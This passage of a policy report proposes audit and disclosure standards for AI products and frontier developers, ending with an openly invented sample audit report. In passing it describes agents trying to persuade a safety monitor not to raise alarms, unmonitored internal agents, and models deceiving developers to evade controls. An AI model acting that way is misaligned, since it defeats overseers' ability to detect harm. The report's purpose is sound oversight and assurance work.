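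A supervisor could review an auditor's work for all its clients, which should expose the template reports that SOC 2 report mills rely on. But supervision would need legislation, money and inspectors who understand AI better than the auditors they inspect. The PCAOB also didn't solve the payment problem, since listed companies still pay their own auditors. As Duflo and colleagues recount, three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law didn't require it.

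Of these remedies, repeating a sample of the audits has the strongest evidence, and it can start without a new law. Each of the accord's companies could pay for a second evaluator next year and let someone else choose that evaluator.

### What accountants and evaluators can each do

Accountants are good at checking whether a record is complete and whether people did what they claim. They can trace a number to its source, pick a sample that the client can't predict, and document their work so that others can review it. NYSSCPA, the New York State accountants' society, reports the AICPA's view that these skills put accountants in a "unique position" to build trust in AI. That is the profession's opinion of itself, and it doesn't show that an accountant can tell a safe model from one that is hiding an ability.

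Evaluators know how to bring out what a model can do and how it might fool a test, but they may have little practice in checking whether a company's incident log is complete. OpenAI explains that earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and judged their answers, whereas current models use tools and act over many steps. An evaluator now has to build a realistic setting, with files, software and perhaps other agents, and work out which of many actions caused a failure. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people evaluated frontier models full-time, most of them in specialised non-profits and government institutes.

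Accountants and AI evaluators can each miss problems that the other would notice. Suppose a developer says that its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions by its internal agents. An evaluator could test this by staging 400 harmful actions, including some in which the agent tries to persuade the monitor not to raise an alarm, and counting how many it catches. An accountant could compare the list of agents with the company's computing bills and discover that a tenth of the agents were never connected to the monitor. Even if the evaluator's test confirmed the 95% figure, the developer could still be missing about 15% of harmful actions overall because of the unconnected agents.

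There are two ways to put such work into one report. In the first, a lead auditor hires the evaluator as a specialist and signs alone, so the reader knows who is responsible. Brundage and colleagues favour this arrangement and cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign them. The arrangement works for checking the monitor's catch rate, because an accountant can follow how the evaluator counted. It works badly when the lead can't judge the specialist's reasoning, as with hidden aims, because the lead is then signing for work they can't check.

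In the second arrangement, the accountant and evaluator each sign a conclusion on their own part, and the report names who checked the link between the two parts. Somebody has to confirm, for example, that the evaluator tested the same model the accountant found in use, because otherwise both conclusions could be correct but about different models.

A change to the AICPA's rules affects the first arrangement. Mullins's *PEEC adopts revised definition of ‘attest engagement team’* reports that the definition explicitly excludes external specialists for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. An accounting firm would therefore not count an outside AI evaluator as a team member when it applies its independence rules. The accountant must still consider whether the evaluator is objective, but readers can't assume that the evaluator met the same tests as the accountant. The report should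 state the evaluator's financial and personal ties to the developer.

### How much the auditor sees

An evaluator can't support a claim about something it couldn't examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides what a developer can grant an evaluator into access to the model, information about it, and time, and combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. These levels describe what an evaluator gets to see, unlike the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how much confidence an audit supports.

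At AL1, the evaluator has "black-box" access: it can send the model questions and read the answers, but it learns little about how the developer built the model. At AL2, the evaluator also gets "grey-box" access, a partial view of the model's workings, and substantial information. At AL3, the evaluator has "white-box" access and can examine the model's internal activity, retrain the model and see comprehensive documentation.

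Partial access to a model can greatly reduce the testing an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only ask questions would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer shows the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, the evaluator can read that answer's probability from a single try. These probabilities can also help an outsider work out the model's size and design, which is one reason developers hesitate to share them.

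The first four rows of this table draw on Charnock and colleagues. The last row covers the documents and interviews that Brundage and colleagues want for audits of a whole company.

| What the auditor can use | A claim it can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | The product refused these harmful requests | The filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may keep the test small |
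| The model before release, including a version without filters (AL1) | Testers could not get this version to help with the attack | Better prompting or a little retraining might bring the ability out |
| Word probabilities and some internal signals, with substantial information (AL2) | The harmful answer is very unlikely, even where testers never saw it | The evaluator can't retrain the model to look for hidden abilities |
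| Full internals and the right to retrain (AL3) | Even deliberate retraining did not produce the ability | The company may have another model |
| Incident reports, decision records, computing records and staff | The company followed its release rules and investigated the incidents in its log | The company may have left something out, unless the auditor samples the original records |

More access doesn't help much without time to use it. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations run for more than 20 working days. They would accept AL1 for a minor update and reserve AL3 for large jumps in ability or when the release decision depends on the result. They believe their levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, which the code doesn't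 spell out.

Only some members of a joint team need the deepest access. An accountant checking whether the bioweapon filters were running needs the system settings and a full list of platforms, but not the model's weights. The evaluator may need the weights but not board minutes. The developer can open up more of the company with less risk of a leak if it gives each person only what the task requires, through accounts that expire when the work ends.

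### A standard for evaluators' working conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, SecureBio and five other organisations founded in December 2025, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It is a checklist with which evaluators can show that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Brundage and colleagues also draw on it for several other conditions:

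- The evaluator's pay does not depend on the findings.
- The evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- The evaluator can choose its own methods.
- Readers learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, what the evaluator could not see and who could restrict publication.

METR has already disclosed such limits in its work on Anthropic. A common checklist would let readers look for the same facts in every evaluation and notice if an evaluator left any out.

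People can easily disagree about what counts as "sufficient" access, so it would help if evaluators also named the access level. Bodkin and colleagues identify a larger gap, which is that AEF-1 doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. Evaluators also wrote the standard for themselves, and meeting it doesn't prove that an evaluator is skilled.

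The developers' own guidance leaves them more discretion. Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, but says its members use them "where appropriate". When the six companies name their auditors this month, they could publish a completed AEF-1 checklist for each one. Buyers would then know what the auditor is allowed to see and whether the company can stop it from publishing, months before the audit produces any findings.

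## What a reference standard for AI disclosure would need to cover

The AEF-1 checklist describes an evaluator's working conditions. A buyer also needs facts about the AI system itself, in the same form from every supplier. Developers, researchers and governments have written templates that cover some of these facts, but none of the main ones requires the supplier of an ordinary AI product to publish measured results and have an auditor check them.

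### Existing templates

Most large developers publish a model card, which describes a model's uses, tests and limits, or a system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model. Each developer largely decides what to include. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns these documents into trading cards, partly to help readers spot gaps in each lab's reporting.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) measures those gaps by scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 41 points, 17 fewer than the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the drop reflects tougher indicators and four companies new to the index, but companies also cooperated less. In 2025, 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points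 for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the paper behind the scores, suggests that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed much more than the others about how they build their models. Business customers may be demanding this information, though four companies are too few to be sure. A high score doesn't mean the product is good or that anyone has checked the disclosures.

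The EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* with boxes showing who may see each answer: the European Commission's AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. The form protects secrets partly by varying how precise the answers must be. A provider gives the AI Office the model's parameter count to two significant figures, but gives the others only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. The form has no field for error rates. Under the code, signatories keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release, and they normally have 14 days to answer a product builder who needs more information.

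*California SB 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The basic contents, such as release date, languages and intended uses, are easy to check but wouldn't help a buyer judge quality. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact secrets, but they must describe, as far as is safe, what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

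SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count.

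*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. It lists the level of detail in companies' safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

NIST's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains the most detailed template. It has fields for a model's version, training, test results, monitoring and incidents, but requires very few of them. A developer must identify and describe the model and, in some cases, give its licence terms. Test results are only recommended and confidence intervals are optional, so a developer could truthfully claim to conform without publishing any error rates.

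Anyone can tighten the NIST template by writing a "profile", a version for a particular industry or purpose that adds fields or makes optional ones required. NIST plans to send the finished text to the US committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI, so it could become an international standard.

But the draft covers only models and datasets. Amironesei and Dunietz left out complete AI systems because they judged documentation practices at that level less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. A companion draft on testing won't provide that guidance either, since NIST says it will not focus on specific test methods.

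### An assurance framework tried on two systems

Kim and colleagues come closer to covering a whole system. In January 2026 they proposed that an assurance process should meet five requirements:

- It examines both how people built the system and how the system performs.
- It covers every stage from the first idea to monitoring, and everyone involved, including the people the system affects.
- It gives assessors clear instructions.
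- It produces specific recommendations.
- It has evidence that it is usable and effective.

The prototype starts with a chart showing who is responsible for what at each stage. An assessor uses it to decide whom to interview and what to ask. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then grades the system from "lagging" to "industry-leading" on dozens of points, with one grade for the process and another for the outcome. A company gets a "basic" outcome grade if it has a procedure for switching off a harmful model, even if it has never tested that procedure. A higher grade requires a tested procedure and automatic alerts.

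The assessor combines these grades into one of four overall ratings. The lowest means the assessor had too little access to evaluate the system. The others mean the system fell short of baseline expectations, met them, or met best practice. Having a separate rating for poor access keeps readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for a clean result.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two tools. They interviewed four employees of a large private company about its tool for tagging business documents, and seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They found problems that an accuracy test would have missed. A leader at the private company said the business had pushed to show it was "doing something in the AI domain", despite little evidence that the project was feasible. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of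 the housing tool could not find out how the model affected the people it was meant to help.

Six experts in AI assurance and governance also reviewed the framework, and most thought it comprehensive. But one said it was less suited to general-purpose AI, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Some suggested that industry-specific versions would make companies more willing to agree.

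These results are encouraging but weak. The researchers ran both trials themselves and used the first to help design the grading scheme, so only the second tested a scheme they had already drafted. They collected no performance data, model documentation or datasets in either trial. The framework's main attraction is that it assesses both process and outcomes, but nobody has yet tried the outcome assessment on real results. The funders included NIST and a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells AI assurance.

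### Rules for a new standard

The standard proposed from here on draws on these templates and on the evidence on audits and measurement. No organisation has adopted it, and the choice of items, the assurance ratings and the sample report are all new. It has a core for every AI vendor and an extra module for frontier developers. Each report would cover one product as customers use it. ISO/IEC 12792 could supply the overall structure, since ISO (2025) presents its classification of AI information as applicable to any organisation and any AI application.

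Four rules would apply to every item:

- A supplier can't leave a field blank. If it hasn't measured something, it writes "not measured" and explains why. SOC 2 lets a company leave out processing integrity without drawing attention to the omission.
- Every rate comes with the underlying counts, the dates and the product version.
- All the results come from the same configuration. Otherwise, a supplier could measure accuracy with the model reasoning for a minute and speed with it answering at once.
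- A profile for each industry specifies the test and the marking rule, because a correct answer in customer service has little in common with a correct shortlist in hiring. NIST's profiles could be used for this.

In the tables below, "opinion" means an auditor could give reasonable assurance today if the supplier has suitable records. "Findings" means an auditor could carry out only agreed-upon procedures. LBMC doubts that auditors can give assurance on AI output, and firms that agree would rate several items lower.

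### Identity, uses and suppliers

| Item and definition | Method and form of the result | Evidence for the auditor | Assurance today | ISO/IEC anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and version: the product with its model, instructions, tools and settings | A list with version numbers and release dates | Deployment records compared with the running product | Opinion | 22989, 12792 |
| Intended use and limits: supported tasks, users and languages, known failures, and uses the supplier advises against | A short text | Contracts, advertising, test results and complaints | Opinion that the text matches the records | 42005, 12792 |
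| Suppliers: outside companies whose models, data or hosting can affect the answers | A named list with model versions and any audit reports | Contracts, bills and network records | Opinion on the list, but not on suppliers' own controls unless the auditor tests them | 42001 |

To confirm a product's identity, an auditor has to check the supplier's list against other evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors of model providers to get a complete inventory of models and compare it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. For a company that uses someone else's model, the auditor could compare the list with bills from model suppliers. An unexplained bill might reveal a second model that handles requests when the main one is busy.

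The list of suppliers would show customers which suppliers have no available audit report, though it wouldn't solve SOC 2's carve-out problem. A vendor would have to write "no audit report available" beside the name of its model's developer. If several customers then asked that developer for a report, it would have a commercial reason to get one.

### Business metrics

| Item and definition | Method and form of the result | Evidence for the auditor | Assurance today | ISO/IEC anchor |
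|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy: share of tasks done correctly under a written rule | People mark a random sample of real tasks; the product also takes a shared industry test. Counts, percentage and 95% interval | Complete logs, the sampling method and a re-marked sample | Opinion on past results | TS 4213 for classification, 25059 for other tasks |
| Wrong answers and abstentions: tasks done wrongly, and tasks the product declined or passed to a person | Separate counts from the same sample | The same, plus records of timeouts | Opinion on past results | TS 4213 in part |
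| Uptime: share of the period in which the product could complete a standard request | An outside monitor sends a request every minute. Percentage and longest outage | Monitor logs and outage records | Opinion | 19086 |
| Latency: time from a request to a finished task | Median and 95th percentile, in seconds | Server logs and independently timed requests | Opinion | 25059 |
| Cost: what the customer pays for each task done correctly | Total charges divided by correct tasks | Invoices, usage records and the accuracy sample | Opinion | None |
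| Data handling: what the supplier stores, for how long, who receives it and whether it trains models on it | Days, recipients, and yes or no for training | Settings, deletion tests and lists of training data | Opinion | 27001, 27701 |
| Change notice: how long before a material change the supplier tells customers | Share of changes with the promised notice, and the shortest notice given | Release records traced back to customer notices | Opinion | 42001 |

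ISO/IEC 19086 covers cloud service agreements, and ISO/IEC 27701 covers privacy. Uptime, latency and billing are the easiest numbers here to audit, because companies already record them automatically and nobody has to judge whether an answer was right.

A disclosure standard would need two tests of accuracy because each has a different weakness. A sample of real tasks shows how the product performed for its customers, but one supplier's customers may ask easier questions than another's. If every supplier takes the same test, buyers can compare the scores, but suppliers may train on the questions or tune their products to them. Buyers should be suspicious of a product that scores much better on the shared test than on real tasks.

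Marking 2,000 conversations at three minutes each would take about 100 hours. A small company could mark 500 and accept more uncertainty. If the measured error rate were 3%, the 95% interval would run from about 1.8% to 4.9%, compared with 2.3% to 3.8% for the larger sample. The standard could let the supplier choose the sample size, as long as the supplier reports the interval beside the rate.

Cost is on the list because an agent that charges less per task can cost more per correct task. Suppose one agent charges 10 cents per task and gets half of its tasks right, while another charges 15 cents and gets 90% right. The first costs 20 cents per correct task and the second about 17 cents, before counting what the customer pays someone to fix the mistakes.

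### Safety metrics and governance controls

| Item and definition | Method and form of the result | Evidence for the auditor | Assurance today | ISO/IEC anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs: replies that break a published list of prohibited content | A fixed set of requests and a named judge, with people rechecking a sample. Rate per 1,000 | The requests, judge settings and re-marked replies | Opinion if different markers give consistent results; otherwise none | 42119 series, in development |
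| Resistance to manipulation: whether hostile or hidden text makes the product break its rules | Independent testers attack it. Successes and attempts for each kind of attack | Attack records, the version tested and a sample of repeated attacks | Opinion on the attacks tried, but not on future ones | 42119 series, in development |
| Unauthorised actions: uses of a tool beyond the agent's written permissions | Software compares every action with the permissions. Count per 10,000 actions | Agent logs matched to payment, email or other outside records | Opinion if the logs are complete | 42001 |
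| Incidents and reporting time: events that harmed someone or could easily have done so | Count by severity, and hours from discovery to notice | Complaints, support requests, alerts and the notices sent | Opinion on recorded incidents, but not on harms nobody noticed | 27035 |
| Governance controls: who is accountable, and how the company approves changes, monitors the product, switches it off and handles appeals | Tests over a period, as in a Type 2 report. Number of controls and every exception | Approvals, access lists, drills and appeal records | Opinion | 42001 |

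Products may differ far more on these measures than on accuracy. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, FAR.AI (2026) reported a hundredfold gap between frontier models' safeguards.

Unauthorised actions are easier to count than harmful replies, provided the supplier has written down what its agent may do. If the rule is "The agent may refund up to $100 to the original card", auditors would all count a $150 refund as unauthorised. They could disagree about that refund if the rule were only "The agent should act responsibly". The supplier would have to publish the permissions along with the count, because an agent permitted to do anything would always have a count of zero.

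The definition of an incident is broader than California's and includes near misses, such as an agent sending a payment to a stranger who returns it. ISO/IEC 27035, a standard on managing information security incidents, could supply a procedure for recording and grading them. The report should also state how the supplier searches for incidents, because a supplier that searches thoroughly will probably report more of them, and buyers could otherwise favor the one that searches least.

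### The module for frontier developers

The core covers a product, so it would miss a developer's unreleased models. The extra module would therefore cover the whole company. It could apply to any developer above SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. California must review these thresholds every year from 2027, so the standard wouldn't need its own process for updating them.

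| Item and definition | Method and form of the result | Evidence for the auditor | Assurance today | ISO/IEC anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results: how much a model can help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks | Tests with safety filters off. Scores, days of testing and the evaluator's access level | Test records and proof of which model the evaluator tested | Opinion that the developer reported the tests accurately, but not on the level of risk | None |
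| Internal use: unreleased models and the agents running on them | Number of models and agents, and share under monitoring | Computing bills compared with the list of agents | Opinion on monitoring coverage | 42001 in part |
| Monitor catch rate: share of staged harmful actions that monitoring flags | An evaluator stages the actions. Caught and missed, by type | Records of the staged actions and alerts | Findings | None |
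| Protection of model weights: controls against theft | Control tests and simulated break-ins | Access logs and the testers' reports | Opinion on controls | 27001 |
| Safety promises: each promise in the developer's published framework | Kept, broken or too vague to test | Decision records written at the time | Opinion on promises specific enough to test | 42001 |

Counting vague promises would reduce the advantage of making them. If one developer kept 38 of 40 promises and another made 30 that nobody could test, readers could see that the first had accepted more scrutiny.

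The report would also state the audit's AI Assurance Level, so that readers know how much the audit depends on trusting the developer. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. An auditor could compare those summaries with the module.

### What to publish and what to restrict

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that one document can't satisfy investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers, because they make different decisions. Benchmark scores may help a customer but probably mean little to an investor. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have an interest in disclosure standards. But accountants already make a similar distinction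 between audiences with SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports.

The proposed standard would have three layers:

| Who sees it | What they see | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A one-page summary with product version, headline results, exceptions, incident counts, items the auditor declined to attest, and the auditor's name and ties to the company | People affected by the product may never be its customers |
| Customers who agree to confidentiality | The full list of controls and tests, results by language and task, and the detailed supplier list | Buyers need it to judge their own risks, but it could help competitors |
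| The auditor, and regulators with legal authority | Test questions, successful attacks, dangerous-capability methods and customer conversations | Publication could spoil the tests, help attackers or expose private information |

A supplier that moved an item to a more restricted layer would have to leave a note describing what it moved and why, as California requires for redactions. If an exact figure is sensitive, the supplier could publish a range instead, as in the EU form.

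The criteria should always be public. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* that in August 2026 the White House reviewed, with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, a framework for evaluating AI models but declined to release it. Evaluators can use an unpublished framework, but outsiders can't tell what a good result under it means. Criteria can be published without the test questions, just as students can know an exam's syllabus and marking scheme without seeing the questions in advance.

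Some suppliers will still refuse to publish bad results. The standard could let them share the report only with customers, but it should then bar them from advertising that they have one, because the report would otherwise become another seal of approval to people who can't read it.

### A sample report

Marlow Desk, its customer-service agent and all the figures below are invented. The report covers 1 January to 31 March 2027. The accuracy and safety tests ran from 1 to 26 March, and their results expire on 26 June or at the next material change, whichever comes first.

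| Item | Result | Auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Marlow Desk Agent 4.2, in use since 24 February. It answers shoppers' questions and can refund up to $100 to the original card | Accurate |
| Limits | English and Spanish only; not for medical or legal advice | Accurate |
| Suppliers | An outside developer's model, version of 9 February, and a cloud host. The developer has no audit report | List accurate; suppliers' controls not tested |
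| Correct in live use | 1,846 of 2,000 conversations: 92.3% (91.0% to 93.4%) | Fairly stated |
| Wrong in live use | 62 of 2,000: 3.1% (2.4% to 4.0%) | Fairly stated |
| Passed to a person | 92 of 2,000: 4.6% (3.8% to 5.6%) | Fairly stated |
| Shared retail test | 941 of 1,000 correct: 94.1% (92.5% to 95.4%) | Fairly stated |
| Uptime | 99.93%; longest outage 51 minutes | Fairly stated |
| Latency | Median 1.8 seconds; 95% of replies within 6.4 seconds | Fairly stated |
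| Cost | 19 cents per conversation; 21 cents per correct one | Fairly stated |
| Data handling | Keeps conversations for 30 days and doesn't train models on them | Accurate |
| Change notice | 6 of 7 material changes had the promised 14 days' notice | Fairly stated; exception in the control |
| Harmful replies | Marlow reports 12 in 3,000 test requests (0.4%) | Auditor declines to attest |
| Manipulation | 9 of 1,500 attacks succeeded | Fairly stated for these attacks only |
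| Unauthorised actions | 3 in 38,400, all refunds to the wrong card | Fairly stated |
| Incidents | 2; Marlow told customers 20 and 31 hours after discovery | Fairly stated for recorded incidents |
| Governance controls | 18 tested, with 1 exception | Effective overall |
| Frontier module | Marlow trains no frontier models | Not applicable |

The auditor noted an exception. On 9 February, the outside developer updated its model without changing the model's name. Marlow noticed two days later and told customers on 14 February. Its control relied on the developer announcing updates in advance. Marlow's managers say they now ask the model a fixed set of questions every day to detect unannounced changes, but the auditor has not tested this new control.

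The auditor gives no conclusion on Marlow's reported rate of 0.4% harmful replies because it considers Marlow's definition of "harmful" an unsuitable criterion. Two people independently marked the same 300 replies using that definition and disagreed about 24 of them, or 8%, which is 20 times the rate Marlow reports. The definition doesn't specify, for example, whether wrong advice about a recalled heater counts as harmful.

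The auditor gives no opinion on the results for harmful replies. It concludes that the other results are fairly stated in all material respects and that the controls were effective overall despite the exception. An accounting firm signs the report and names the specialist firm that ran the attacks. The accountants confirm that the specialists tested the version customers were using.

A retailer that expects 100,000 similar conversations a quarter could use the report to plan for roughly 2,400 to 4,000 wrong answers. It might ask for a contract that fixes the model version, and lower the refund limit until Marlow explains the three misdirected payments. A retailer that sells heaters or medicines should also get a better definition of harmful replies and a new test before letting the agent talk to customers.
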